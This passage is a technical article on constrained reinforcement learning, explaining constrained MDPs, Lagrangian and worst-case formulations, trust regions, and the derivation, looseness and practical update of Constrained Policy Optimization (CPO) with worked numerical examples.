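# Constrained policy optimisation for safe reinforcement learning and its use of worst-case objectives

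## Constrained decision problems before 2017

Constrained reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent learns by trial and error to earn as much reward as it can while keeping one or more separately measured costs below set limits. The agent may be a robot, control software or any other program that repeatedly acts and observes the result. Reward measures success at the task, and the costs count events the designer wants to be rare, such as collisions.

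In ordinary trial-and-error learning, an agent is free to try anything, including actions that cause harm. In *Constrained Policy Optimization*, Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017) gave the example of an industrial robot arm that could damage itself or hurt people nearby while learning to assemble a product. They presented their method, CPO, as the first general one to keep neural networks close to their cost limits at every update. Related work replaces the fixed limit with a worst-case objective, looking for the behaviour whose worst result is best. The two approaches share most of their mathematics, much of which operations researchers had worked out by the end of the 1990s.

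### Policies, returns and costs

The usual model of repeated decisions is the Markov decision process (MDP). At each step, the agent takes an action a in the current state s and receives a reward R. The environment then moves to a next state s' with probability P(s'|s,a), which depends only on the current state and action. The agent's policy π gives the probability π(a|s) of each action in each state. In recent work, the policy is usually a neural network, and training adjusts its parameters.

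The return of a policy is the expected sum of its rewards, with later rewards counting for less:

J(π) = E[ R_0 + γR_1 + γ²R_2 + … ]

E stands for the average over everything random, including the starting state and the agent's own choices. The discount factor γ is at least 0 and less than 1. At γ = 0.99, a reward a hundred steps away is multiplied by about 0.37.

The value V(s) is the policy's expected return from state s onwards. The action value Q(s,a) is the expected return when the agent first takes action a in state s and follows the policy afterwards. The advantage, A(s,a) = Q(s,a) − V(s), measures how much better action a is than the policy's average behaviour in that state.

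A constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) adds costs C_1, …, C_m, each with a limit d_1, …, d_m. Every cost has its own expected discounted sum J_C(π), defined exactly as the return is, and its own advantage, where a positive number now means a costlier action. A policy that meets every limit is feasible. The problem is to

maximise J(π) subject to J_Ci(π) ≤ d_i for every i.

Eitan Altman's book *Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (1999) is the standard reference, and nearly all later work on safe reinforcement learning starts from its formulation.

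In the simplest interesting case, a robot chooses once between going fast, with a reward of 10 and a cost of 1, and going slow, with a reward of 4 and no cost. Its expected cost may not exceed 0.2. If the robot goes fast with probability p, its expected return is 4 + 6p and its expected cost is p. The best feasible policy therefore goes fast with probability 0.2 and has an expected return of 5.2. The limit holds only on average, so the robot still incurs the full cost of 1 in a fifth of runs.

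### Exact solutions for small problems

When states and actions are few and the transition probabilities are known, a computer can solve a CMDP exactly by linear programming, the standard technique for maximising a linear quantity under linear limits. Csaba Szepesvári (2020), in *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis*, gives a compact account of how. One stops working with the policy directly and works with how often it does each thing. Let

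x(s,a) = (1 − γ) Σ_t γ^t Pr(s_t = s, a_t = a)

be the discounted share of time that a policy spends in state s taking action a. These shares, which together form the policy's occupancy measure, add up to one. The return equals Σ x(s,a)R(s,a) divided by 1 − γ, and each cost has the same form, so both are linear in x. The program is then:

- maximise Σ x(s,a)R(s,a) over all x(s,a) ≥ 0
- subject to Σ x(s,a)C_i(s,a) ≤ (1 − γ)d_i for each limit
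- and Σ_a x(s,a) = (1 − γ)μ(s) + γ Σ_{s',a'} P(s|s',a')x(s',a') for each state, where μ(s) is the probability of starting in s.

The last line requires the time spent in a state to match the rate at which the agent starts there or arrives from elsewhere. Dividing each x(s,a) in the solution by the total for state s gives the policy. For the robot, the two variables x(fast) and x(slow) sum to one, and the limit is x(fast) ≤ 0.2. The optimum is at the corner where x(fast) = 0.2.

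An ordinary MDP always has an optimal policy that picks one action in each state, but a constrained MDP may need a policy that randomises. With n constraints, there is an optimal policy that randomises in at most n states. *Constrained Discounted Dynamic Programming* extends this result to problems with countably many states, where an optimal policy needs at most n more actions than a non-randomised policy uses.

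The best policy can also depend on where the agent starts. Szepesvári gives a two-state example in which the constrained score must average at least zero. Starting on the right earns +1 on that score, and moving from left to right earns −1. If 80 per cent of starts are on the left, the best policy moves from there only one time in four. If only half are, it can always move, because the +1 from starting on the right offsets the −1 from moving. *On constrained Markov decision processes* (1996) reports that the unique optimal policy may also violate Bellman's principle of optimality, under which the rest of an optimal plan should itself be optimal from whatever state the agent has reached. An expected-cost limit applies to the average over all possible runs, so a policy that looks too cautious or too bold in one state may still be right overall.

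It is hard to persuade people to use randomised policies in practice. Szepesvári raises concerns about accountability and reproducibility, for instance in autonomous driving. Ruling out randomisation can also lower the reward, since a robot that must choose one speed permanently has to go slow and earns 4. It makes the search harder too. Deciding whether any deterministic policy meets the limits is NP-hard, so nobody knows an efficient algorithm that works in general.

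The bigger obstacle for modern uses is size, because the linear program needs a variable for every pair of state and action and a full table of transition probabilities. A walking robot's joint angles are continuous, so its states and transitions can't be listed this way.

### Why a fixed penalty is an awkward safety limit

The obvious shortcut is to subtract a penalty from the reward, giving R − νC with ν fixed, and train with any ordinary method. Ray, Achiam and Amodei (2019), in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, made two objections. First, a designer who knows the acceptable level of cost has no formula for the right penalty and can test a choice only by training. Too small a penalty gives unsafe behaviour, and with too large a one the agent may learn nothing useful. Second, even a penalty that yields a safe final policy does nothing to keep the agent within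 the limit during training.

A fixed penalty also cannot single out the policy the robot needs, which is to go fast one time in five. With a penalty of 5, going fast is worth 10 − 5 = 5 and going slow is worth 4, so the robot always goes fast and reaches five times its limit. With a penalty of 7, it always goes slow and earns 1.2 less reward than the limit allows. With a penalty of exactly 6, both actions are worth 4, so every policy ties, including always going fast.

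Szepesvári makes the same argument in general terms. A penalised problem is an ordinary MDP, so some deterministic policy is optimal for it. If every deterministic policy is worse than the best randomised one under the limit, solving the penalised problem may give the wrong answer, even with the ideal penalty. He takes this as evidence against a narrow reading of Richard Sutton's reward hypothesis, the claim that maximising the expected sum of one reward signal can capture all goals and purposes. In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2023) later set out to specify the exact conditions under which the hypothesis holds. In a problem with many states, the differences between one deterministic policy and the next can be much smaller than in the robot example, so a well-tuned penalty may come close enough to the right answer. The penalty still has to be tuned, however,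 and the risk during learning remains.

Constrained methods still require a correct specification of what is unsafe. Ray and colleagues acknowledge the criticism that a badly designed cost function is as dangerous as a badly designed reward, and that constrained learning therefore only moves the problem. They reply that people can supply data for learning costs just as they can for rewards, and that a cost for striking a human stays relevant whatever the robot is building. They conjecture that separating costs from rewards in this way is useful in practice.

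### The price of cost as a game

Instead of guessing the penalty, one can treat it as a second unknown and look for it together with the policy. For a single limit the Lagrangian, named after the eighteenth-century mathematician Lagrange, is

L(π, ν) = J(π) − ν(J_C(π) − d), with ν ≥ 0.

The constraint multiplier ν is the price of one unit of cost. Suppose that an opponent sees the policy and then sets the price so as to make L as small as possible. If the policy exceeds its limit, the bracket is positive, and the opponent can drive L down without end by raising the price. If the policy is feasible, the bracket is zero or negative, so the opponent can do no better than to make the whole second term vanish, and L equals the plain return. Hence

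max over π of min over ν ≥ 0 of L(π, ν)

has the same solution as the constrained problem. The limit has gone, and an adversary has taken its place.

For the robot, L = 4 + 6p − ν(p − 0.2). If the opponent moves first, the robot's best reply is to go fast when ν is 6 or less, which gives L = 10 − 0.8ν, and to go slow when ν is 6 or more, which gives L = 4 + 0.2ν. The opponent does best at ν = 6, where L = 5.2, the same value the robot secures when it moves first. When the two orders of play give the same value, mathematicians say there is no duality gap. For small CMDPs, the absence of a gap follows from the linear program, and *Constrained Markov decision processes with total cost criteria* (Altman, 1998) established it for a wider class under suitable conditions.

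The multiplier also measures how much the best return rises per unit of extra cost allowed. Increasing the robot's limit from 0.2 to 0.3 raises its best return from 5.2 to 5.8, a gain of 6 per unit.

The right value of ν still does not identify the right policy, because at ν = 6 every value of p gives L = 5.2. Szepesvári compares this with rock-paper-scissors. Against someone who plays all three moves at random, every strategy does equally well, but only random play cannot be exploited. If the robot goes fast with probability p = 0.3, the opponent can lower L by raising ν. At p = 0.1, the opponent can lower L to 4.6 by setting ν to zero. At p = 0.2, changing ν has no effect on L.

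Primal-dual methods turn this game into a training procedure. They improve the policy against the current price, measure its cost, and then move the price by a small step. Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs*, give the standard rule:

ν ← ν + α(J_C(π) − d),

where α is a step size and ν may not fall below zero. The price rises while the policy is over its limit and falls while there is room to spare. The robot already hints at a weakness of such schemes, since its best reply flips from always slow to always fast as the price crosses 6, and policy and price can chase each other in circles.

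### From a limit to a worst case

The same game appears when nobody has set a limit and the aim is to do as well as possible on the worst of several scores. Let J_1(π), …, J_n(π) be returns under different circumstances: different environments, say, or different people served. The maximin problem is to choose the policy whose smallest return is largest. It equals

maximise t subject to J_i(π) ≥ t for every i.

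A worst-case objective can be written as a constrained problem that maximises a variable t while requiring each of the policy's returns to be at least t. For a fixed policy, the largest t that meets these constraints is the smallest return, so maximising t also maximises the minimum return. This is called the epigraph form. The limit is a variable here, but methods built for fixed limits often carry over with small changes.

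Suppose the robot serves two people. The first gets 10 if it goes fast and 4 if it goes slow, while the second gets 2 if it goes fast and 8 if it goes slow. The worse-off person is the second, with 2, if the robot always goes fast, and the first, with 4, if it always goes slow. Going fast one time in three gives both an expected 6, and no policy gives the worse-off person a higher expected amount.

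Prices work here too, with one difference. Putting a price w_i on each condition gives

t + Σ w_i(J_i(π) − t) = (1 − Σ w_i)t + Σ w_i J_i(π).

Since t can be any number, the maximum over t is finite only if the multipliers sum to one. The opponent therefore chooses how much weight to put on each score. In the example, each weight is one half, so both actions are worth 6 and the robot is again indifferent. In a CMDP, by contrast, the opponent can raise the multiplier on a broken limit without bound, because the designer requires the policy to meet that limit however much reward it loses. With a maximin objective, the designer seeks only the highest attainable minimum score, however low that may be.

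### Small steps and trust regions

Neural network policies need another way of searching, and the main one proceeds by steps. The programmer runs the current policy, estimates from the recorded runs which actions did better than average, and shifts probability towards those actions. How far to shift is the difficult part. Achiam and colleagues start from an exact identity that they credit to Kakade and Langford (2002). If a new policy π' replaces π, then

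J(π') − J(π) = E[A(s,a)] / (1 − γ),

where A is the advantage under the old policy, but the states and actions in the average are the ones that the new policy will encounter. The recorded data come from the old policy. Practitioners use the old policy's states anyway, which is accurate for very small changes and less so for larger ones. A robot that has only ever cornered at walking pace has no records of what happens when it corners at a run.

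Trust-region methods answer this by allowing only new policies that stay near the old one. They measure nearness by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which for a given state is

D_KL(π' ‖ π) = Σ_a π'(a|s) log( π'(a|s) / π(a|s) ).

The divergence is zero when the two policies agree and grows as they separate. Its value depends on the order of the two policies, which varies between papers. For the robot, raising the probability of going fast from 0.2 to 0.3 gives a divergence of about 0.03, while raising it from 0.2 to 1 gives about 1.6. A bound of 0.05 would allow the first change but not the second.

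*Proximal Policy Optimization Smoothed Algorithm* (2020) traces the idea of holding a new policy near the old one to an earlier algorithm, relative entropy policy search. The version that later work built on came from Schulman and colleagues (2015), in *Trust Region Policy Optimization*, usually shortened to TRPO. Each TRPO update solves

maximise E[A(s,a)] subject to average D_KL ≤ δ,

where the data supply the states and δ is a small number that the programmer picks. The theory called for a bound on the divergence in every state, which is impractical when there are very many. Schulman and colleagues replaced it with the average over visited states, a shortcut that they called heuristic, and found that performance in their experiments was similar. Achiam (2016), in *Easy Monotonic Policy Iteration*, then supplied some of the missing justification, in the form of a limit on how much return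 a single TRPO step can lose when only the average divergence is under control.

A trust region restricts how much behaviour changes rather than how much harm it does. The robot's step from 0.2 to 0.3 is small in KL divergence but still puts its expected cost 50 per cent over the limit.

### What existed in 2016

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei et al., 2016) listed safe exploration as one of five research problems, alongside negative side effects, reward hacking, scalable oversight and robustness to unfamiliar environments. The problem is how to keep an agent, such as the paper's running example of a cleaning robot, from trying actions with very bad consequences while it is learning. A safe policy at the end of training is not enough, because the agent must also avoid serious harm during training, when it does not yet know which actions are dangerous.

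Kushwaha and colleagues describe a 2015 survey by García and Fernández that divided safe reinforcement learning methods into those that change what the agent optimises and those that change how it explores. The first group included both constrained objectives and worst-case objectives, and worst-case objectives date back at least to work by Heger in 1994. Very little of this work applied to neural networks with thousands of parameters.

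Uchibe and Doya's 2007 method did search directly over policies. It follows the gradient, the direction in which small parameter changes raise the return fastest. When a cost has reached its limit, the method projects the gradient onto the directions that would not increase that cost, so that learning moves along the boundary. Achiam and colleagues point out that this projection deals with limits that already bind and cannot prevent a policy from becoming unsafe in the first place, because a step that begins well inside the limit may end outside it. They also considered a 2015 method by Bou Ammar and colleagues, which came with safety guarantees but needed a computationally demanding optimisation inside every update and assumed that constraints are linear in the policy's parameters, which is not true for neural networks.

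*Risk-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Percentile Risk Criteria* (Chow, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues, 2015) was the most developed primal-dual work. It went beyond limits on average cost, with one kind of limit on the probability of a very costly run and another on the average cost of the worst runs. The objective is a cost to minimise, where other work maximises a reward, so the algorithms adjust the policy to lower the Lagrangian and the multiplier to raise it. For problems with finitely many states and actions, Chow and colleagues proved that the algorithms converge to a locally optimal policy, one that no small change improves. The proof assumes, among other things, that some policy stays strictly below the limit. They tested the algorithms on deciding when to stop and accept a cost, and on recommending advertisements.

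A convergence guarantee applies only to the end of training. Until the multiplier has risen high enough, the policy can exceed its limit by any amount, and a physical robot can cause or suffer damage during those runs. Achiam and colleagues wrote in 2017 that no existing method for policy search in continuous CMDPs guaranteed that every policy during learning would satisfy the constraints.

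## The 2017 bound on how far one update can break a limit

To keep every policy within its limits during training, an algorithm has to predict a new policy's constraint costs before running it. Achiam and colleagues make this prediction from data collected with the old policy and prove a bound on the prediction's error. The claim that CPO stays close to its limits at every update depends on this bound. However, at the settings used in their experiments, the bound is too loose to rule out much.

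### Predicting cost from old records

The prediction starts from the identity given earlier for returns, which holds for costs in the same form. Let x_π(s) be the discounted share of time that policy π spends in state s. Then

J_C(π') − J_C(π) = E_{s∼π', a∼π'}[A_C(s,a)] / (1 − γ),

where π is the old policy, π' is the new one, and A_C is the cost advantage under the old policy. The label s∼π' means that each state counts in proportion to x_π'(s), and a∼π' means that the new policy picks the action.

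The proof uses the fact that, on average, the advantage of a step equals the cost of that step plus γV_C(s') − V_C(s), where V_C is the old policy's expected future cost. In the discounted sum of these terms along a run of the new policy, every V_C except the first appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so they cancel. This leaves the run's total discounted cost minus V_C of the starting state, which averages to J_C(π') − J_C(π).

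Suppose a robot walks along a ledge. At each step, its policy picks a careless move with probability 0.001. After a careless move, the robot falls, never gets up and incurs a cost of 1 at every later step. With γ = 0.995, it spends about 17 per cent of its discounted time on the ground, and its expected cost is 33.2. A new policy that makes careless moves twice as often raises that share to 28 per cent and the expected cost to 56.9, an increase of 23.7.

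The identity requires runs of the new policy. Agnihotri, Jain and Luo (2024) point out in *ACPO* that these do not exist until after the update. An optimiser also has to compare many candidate policies within one update, and running each of them to measure its cost would expose the robot to the danger the limit is meant to prevent.

The new policy's actions cause less trouble. The old records show many states together with the actions taken there, and multiplying each entry by π'(a|s)/π(a|s) gives the average for the new policy's choices in the same states. Achiam and colleagues therefore change the actions but keep the old states:

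predicted change in cost = E_{s∼π, a∼π'}[A_C(s,a)] / (1 − γ).

They call this a surrogate.

For the robot on the ledge, the surrogate predicts an increase of 27.7, which is 4 too high because the old policy keeps the robot upright for longer than the new one, and extra carelessness matters only while it is upright. The surrogate can also predict too small an increase. For example, a new policy might enter a crowded workshop more often and drive faster once inside. The old policy's records contain few visits to the workshop, so the surrogate gives the faster driving too little weight.

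### How far the visited states can shift

The surrogate's error comes from states that the new policy visits more or less often than the old one did, and only if the new behaviour in those states changes expected cost. Written out, the error is

Σ_s [x_π'(s) − x_π(s)] · E_{a∼π'}[A_C(s,a)] / (1 − γ).

Achiam and colleagues bound the two factors separately. For the second, they take its largest size in any state:

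ε_C = max over s of | E_{a∼π'}[A_C(s,a)] |.

ε_C is the most that one step of the new policy, followed by a return to the old one, could change expected future cost. The error is then at most ε_C/(1 − γ) times the total shift Σ_s |x_π'(s) − x_π(s)|. "Constrained Policy Optimization" notes that splitting the product in other ways might lead to useful new bounds.

Lemma 3 in their appendix, which they believed to be new, bounds the total shift. It measures the difference between two policies in a state by total variation,

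D_TV(π'‖π)[s] = ½ Σ_a |π'(a|s) − π(a|s)|,

which is 0 when the policies agree and 1 when they have no action in common. The lemma is

Σ_s |x_π'(s) − x_π(s)| ≤ (2γ/(1 − γ)) · E_{s∼π}[D_TV(π'‖π)[s]].

For a finite number of states, the proof uses the matrix P_π of transition probabilities under each policy, and the exact relation

x_π' − x_π = γ (I − γP_π')⁻¹ (P_π' − P_π) x_π.

The term (P_π' − P_π)x_π is the effect of using the new policy for one step from the old policy's states. The total size of this effect is at most twice the average total variation. The inverse matrix carries the effect through all later steps. In the worst case the effect never fades, so its discounted total is 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1 − γ) times its original size. The extra γ appears because both policies begin in the same states, so their states can first differ one step later.

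On the ledge, the two policies differ by 0.001 while the robot is upright, and the average over the old policy's states is 0.00083. The lemma therefore limits the total shift to 0.33. The actual shift is 0.24, so this step loosens the bound very little. A shift of 0.24 is large for a change that affects one move in a thousand, because a single fall determines everything that happens afterwards.

### From Theorem 1 to Proposition 2

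Theorem 1 combines these steps in a more general form. Let f be any function that assigns a number to each state, and write g for R(s,a,s') + γf(s') − f(s). Define

L_f = E_{s∼π, a∼π}[(π'(a|s)/π(a|s) − 1) · g],

and let ε_f be the largest size, over all states, of the average of g under the new policy's actions. Then

| J(π') − J(π) − L_f/(1 − γ) | ≤ (2γε_f/(1 − γ)²) · E_{s∼π}[D_TV(π'‖π)[s]].

The function f serves as a guess at future return. If f were the new policy's own value function, ε_f would be zero and the prediction would be exact, but computing that function for every candidate is too expensive. Achiam and colleagues use the old policy's value function instead, which turns L_f into the expected advantage. Corollary 1 gives the resulting lower bound on return, and Corollary 2 gives the upper bound on cost:

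J_C(π') ≤ J_C(π) + E_{s∼π, a∼π'}[A_C(s,a)]/(1 − γ) + (2γε_C/(1 − γ)²) · E_{s∼π}[D_TV(π'‖π)[s]].

For the robot, the three terms are 33.2, 27.7 and 11.0, so the corollary guarantees an expected cost below 72. The true expected cost is 56.9.

Earlier bounds, by Pirotta and colleagues in 2013 and by Schulman and colleagues in the TRPO paper, used the largest total variation between the old and new policies in any state. Suppose a new policy behaves completely differently in one state, where the old policy spent a thousandth of its discounted time, and identically everywhere else. The largest difference is 1, but the average, which the 2017 bound uses, is 0.001. A programmer can estimate the average from recorded runs, but can't check every state of a walking robot to find the largest difference. The theorem also justifies TRPO's use of an average. The paper acknowledges that Peter Chen independently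 derived an equivalent bound at about the same time.

The improvement is only partial because ε_C is still a maximum over all states. A state that the old policy almost never visits can make ε_C large while barely affecting the average difference.

Trust-region methods limit KL divergence rather than total variation, so one more step is necessary. Pinsker's inequality states that D_TV ≤ √(D_KL/2) for any two probability distributions. Since an average of square roots is never more than the square root of the average, it follows that

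E_{s∼π}[D_TV(π'‖π)[s]] ≤ √( ½ · E_{s∼π}[D_KL(π'‖π)[s]] ).

If the average KL divergence is at most δ, the average total variation is at most √(δ/2). This bound can be very loose when the change concerns rare actions. In the ledge example, Pinsker's inequality gives a bound of 0.0127, but the actual average total variation is 0.00083. Using the larger figure in Corollary 2 raises the guaranteed maximum from 72 to 229. That exceeds the highest possible discounted cost, 1/(1 − γ) = 200, which is the cost for a robot that starts on the ground.

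CPO's update, in its exact form, is

- maximise E_{s∼π, a∼π'}[A(s,a)]
- subject to J_C(π) + E_{s∼π, a∼π'}[A_C(s,a)]/(1 − γ) ≤ d
- and average D_KL(π'‖π) ≤ δ.

The second line keeps the predicted cost within the limit. The true cost can be higher only by the error term, which gives Proposition 2:

J_C(π') ≤ d + √(2δ) · γ · ε_C / (1 − γ)².

As before, d is the cost limit, γ is the discount factor and δ is the largest average KL divergence allowed in one update. If there are several limits, the proposition applies to each separately.

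Similarly, Proposition 1 shows that a single TRPO update can lower the return by at most √(2δ)·γ·ε/(1 − γ)², where ε is the corresponding maximum for reward advantages. The current policy is always a candidate and has a predicted gain of zero, so the chosen policy's predicted gain cannot be negative. The same argument applies to CPO whenever the current policy is within its limits.

### The bound at the paper's own settings

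Achiam and colleagues used γ = 0.995 and δ = 0.01 in all their experiments. They do not put these numbers into Proposition 2, so the figures that follow are calculations from their settings and not results that they reported. The excess term is

√0.02 × 0.995 × ε_C / 0.005² ≈ 5,629 × ε_C.

Several tasks in "Constrained Policy Optimization" assigned a cost of 1 to each step in an unsafe state and 0 to every other step, so the discounted cost could never exceed 200. Two of these tasks used a limit of d = 10. With that limit, the bound reaches 200 when ε_C is about 0.034, and it is uninformative above that value. In another task, a simulated robot collected apples among eight bombs and incurred a cost of 1 for each bomb it touched. The limit there was 0.1 and the total cost could not exceed 8, so the bound is informative only if ε_C is below about 0.0014.

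A value of 0.034 is very demanding because one step of the new behaviour must not change expected future cost by more than 0.034 in any state, on a scale that runs to 200. For the robot on the ledge, ε_C is 0.166, about five times that value, although the average KL divergence is only a thirtieth of what δ = 0.01 allows. Because ε_C uses absolute values, it is also large when the new policy is much safer than the old one in some state.

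Reducing the multiplier by a factor of 100, from 5,629 to 56, requires shrinking the trust region δ by a factor of 10,000, from 0.01 to 0.000001. In practice ε_C would fall as well, since nearly identical policies usually have small expected advantages, but δ limits only the average difference between the policies, so it does not guarantee a small expected advantage in every state.

The main cause of the looseness is the factor (1 − γ)². At γ = 0.99, the multiplier would be about 1,400. Raising γ to 0.995 doubles the number of future steps that matter and roughly quadruples the excess. *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026), which adapts CPO's analysis to a second kind of constraint, has the same factor in its bound and notes that the guarantee weakens as γ approaches 1 unless the trust region shrinks to match.

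Some tasks have no discounting, and the designer wants to limit the average cost per step over an indefinitely long run. CPO's bound does not apply to these tasks. Agnihotri and colleagues replace the discount-based factor with one calculated from the eigenvalues of the transition matrix, which describe how quickly the influence of the starting state fades. Their result requires every state to be reachable from every other, so it would not cover the ledge, where a fall is permanent.

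For tasks of fixed length, *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Finite-Horizon Gradient-based Estimation* (2024) gives a bound with no discount factor. One update can exceed the cost limit by at most half the product of the permitted step size and the largest second derivative of the cost between the old and new parameters. A programmer does not know that derivative in advance either, so this bound also shows how the excess shrinks with smaller steps but does not give a usable number.

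Proposition 2 establishes that the excess over the limit goes to zero as the trust region shrinks, provided ε_C stays bounded, and it holds for any class of policies, including neural networks. But one could seldom predict from the proposition alone that CPO would stay near a limit of 10 in an experiment with these settings. If it does, the likely reason is that the surrogate was far more accurate than the worst case.

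### The safe update and the one CPO uses

The same theory yields an update with a much stronger guarantee. Achiam and colleagues describe it first and then set it aside. Instead of a trust region, it subtracts a penalty from the objective and adds another to the predicted cost:

- maximise E_{s∼π, a∼π'}[A(s,a)] − α√D
- subject to J_C(π) + E_{s∼π, a∼π'}[A_C(s,a)]/(1 − γ) + β√D ≤ d,

where D is the average KL divergence between the two policies. By Corollary 2 and Pinsker's inequality, β = √2·γ·ε_C/(1 − γ)² is large enough to make the left side of the constraint an upper bound on the new policy's true cost. Any policy that satisfies the constraint is therefore feasible. The current policy satisfies it with no penalty, so an algorithm that starts from a feasible policy always has somewhere to go. With a suitable α, its return never falls from one update to the next.

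Achiam and colleagues rejected this update for practical use because its penalties are very large when γ is close to 1. If γ is 0.995 and ε_C is 0.1, β is about 5,600. If the current policy's expected cost is also 5 below the limit, a step that leaves the predicted cost unchanged may have an average KL divergence of at most 0.0000008, roughly 13,000 times smaller than the 0.01 in their experiments. The programmer would also need a reliable upper estimate of ε_C, which is a maximum over all states and so cannot be determined from a finite set of runs. For costs of 0 or 1 per step, the smallest value certain to be large enough without further knowledge is 200.

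CPO removes both penalties and limits the KL divergence directly, which allows much larger steps. Its cost constraint applies to the predicted cost rather than an upper bound on the true cost, so the new policy can exceed the limit even if the starting policy was feasible and the update is solved exactly.

Published descriptions of CPO's guarantee are inconsistent. In their abstract, Achiam and colleagues promise "near-constraint satisfaction at each iteration", which Proposition 2 supports. Their review of earlier work claims that the method "guarantees constraint satisfaction throughout training", and Achiam repeats that wording in his doctoral thesis, *Exploration and Safety in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), but only the penalised update has that property. In *Embedding Safety into RL*, Milosevic, Müller and Scherf (2024) write that CPO guarantees constraint satisfaction in the limit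 of infinitely many samples. This also overstates the guarantee, because unlimited data would make the surrogate exact as an average over the old policy's states but would not show which states the new policy will visit.

A further error comes from estimating the current cost and all the advantages from a finite number of runs, because Proposition 2 assumes that the algorithm knows them exactly. *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* mentions that its own bounds and CPO's both leave out this error. Milosevic and colleagues give noisy estimates of the cost advantage as one reason why CPO tends to swing back and forth across its limit in practice.

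### The worst case of one update

The "worst-case constraint violation" in the heading of Proposition 2 means only the largest error that the surrogate could make in a single update, given δ, γ and ε_C. The constrained quantity is still an expected cost, so a policy that costs 200 in one run out of twenty and nothing in the rest counts the same under Proposition 2 as one that costs 10 every time.

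The bound also assumes a fixed environment. Its proof uses the same transition probabilities for both policies, so the bound doesn't cover a robot that trains on a dry floor and then works on a wet one. Optimising for the worst case over environments requires a different objective, one that lets the transition probabilities vary.

The excesses do not necessarily add up over a long training run, because each update measures the current policy's cost again and compares the prediction with the original limit d. An overshoot of 3 in one update does not raise the next update's allowed overshoot to 6. This holds only while the update has a solution. If a policy is so far over its limit that no candidate in the trust region has a predicted cost of d or less, Proposition 2 no longer applies, and CPO has to switch to a separate recovery step that only reduces cost.

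## How CPO enforces a limit during training

Finding the exact best neural network policy within a trust region and a cost limit takes too much computation. Achiam and colleagues therefore solve a simplified version of the problem at every update and check the answer against recorded data before applying it. The bound in Proposition 2 is too loose to show that the resulting policies stay near their limits, so the main evidence for CPO's safety during training came from the experiments in the 2017 paper.

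### One update from start to finish

Algorithm 1 in the paper repeats four steps:

1. Run the current policy and record the states, actions, rewards and costs.
2. Estimate from these records how small parameter changes would affect reward, cost and behaviour, and how far the policy is from its limit.
3. Compute a proposed step, or a recovery step if nothing in the trust region meets the limit.
4. Shorten the proposed step until it passes a set of checks on the same records, then apply it.

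The second step produces four quantities. The gradient g gives the effect of each parameter on predicted reward, and b does the same for predicted cost. The matrix H describes how quickly the average KL divergence grows as the parameters move. The current excess is c = J_C(π) − d, which is negative while the policy is within its limit. If x is the change in the parameters, the simplified problem is to

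- maximise g·x
- subject to c + b·x ≤ 0
- and ½ x·Hx ≤ δ,

where the dot means multiplying matching entries and adding up the results.

The first two lines approximate predicted reward and predicted cost as linear functions of x, which is accurate for small steps. The third approximates the average KL divergence, which is zero at x = 0 and can't be negative, so it has no slope there and its leading term is quadratic. H gives more weight to parameters that change behaviour more. If H had 100 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, a change of 0.1 in the first parameter would count as much toward the trust-region limit as a change of 1 in the second.

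Of the four quantities, Achiam and colleagues had the most difficulty with b. They estimated advantages by mixing recorded outcomes with the predictions of a value network, using a parameter between 0 and 1 to control how much weight later outcomes received. For the more complex simulated robots, setting this parameter to 1 for costs made b much too large, and the algorithm took unsafe steps. They used 0.5 instead, although 0.92 worked nearly as well. The steps were probably unsafe because an inflated b makes a small correction look sufficient, so a policy that is over its limit changes too little to get back under it.

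### A worked step with two parameters

Suppose a policy has only two parameters, H is the identity matrix and δ is 0.5. The trust region is then a circle of radius 1 around the current policy. Let g = (1, 1), so that raising either parameter increases predicted reward equally, and b = (1, 0), so that only the first parameter affects cost. The policy's cost is 0.2 below its limit, so c = −0.2.

With no cost limit, the best step goes as far as possible in the direction of g, to (0.71, 0.71), and gains 1.41 in predicted reward. It also raises predicted cost by 0.71, which puts the policy 0.51 over its limit. Shortening the step until it meets the limit gives (0.2, 0.2) and a gain of only 0.4.

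CPO changes the direction of the update as well as its length. The cost limit allows the first parameter to rise by at most 0.2. The second has no effect on cost, so CPO raises it as far as the trust region allows. The resulting update is (0.2, 0.98), with a gain of 1.18.

### Finding the two multipliers

With thousands of parameters, nobody can find the step by looking at a circle. CPO puts a price on each restriction instead: the constraint multiplier ν for cost and a second multiplier, λ, for the trust region. For given prices the best step is

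x = H⁻¹(g − νb) / λ.

The expression in brackets is the gradient of reward minus ν times cost, exactly as with a fixed penalty, and λ controls the length of the step. Substituting this step back into the problem leaves a much smaller one, known as the dual:

minimise (q − 2νr + ν²s)/(2λ) − νc + λδ over λ > 0 and ν ≥ 0,

where q = g·H⁻¹g, r = g·H⁻¹b and s = b·H⁻¹b. With m limits, the dual has m + 1 unknowns however large the network is.

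For a single limit, Achiam and colleagues derived a closed form, so the computer needs no search at all. If the ordinary TRPO step already meets the limit, ν is zero and λ = √(q/(2δ)). Otherwise,

λ = √( (q − r²/s) / (2δ − c²/s) ) and ν = (r + λc)/s.

In the example, q = 2, r = 1 and s = 1, which gives λ ≈ 1.02 and ν ≈ 0.80. The step is therefore (1 − 0.80, 1)/1.02, or (0.2, 0.98) as before. Allowing another 0.1 of cost would raise the gain by about 0.07, slightly less than 0.1 × ν, because each further unit of cost adds less reward.

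The formula in the paper's appendix gives a different step. The trust region there is x·Hx ≤ δ, without the main text's factor of one half, so the appendix formulas have δ where they should have 2δ. At the example's settings, they give (0.2, 0.68), which uses only half of the permitted divergence. The dual in the main text also omits the half, but the formula for the recovery step includes it, and Achiam left both unchanged in his thesis. OmniSafe (2023), an open-source library of safe reinforcement learning methods, uses 2δ throughout.

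Recent work still uses CPO's update. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents it with the factor of one half included and describes CPO as more mathematically structured than a primal-dual method but harder to implement. *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration* (2026) keeps the same linear and quadratic approximations and changes only the cost estimate used in them.

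CPO's ν plays the same role as the Lagrange multiplier in a primal-dual method, but CPO calculates it from scratch at every update instead of adjusting the previous value.

### Avoiding the full curvature matrix

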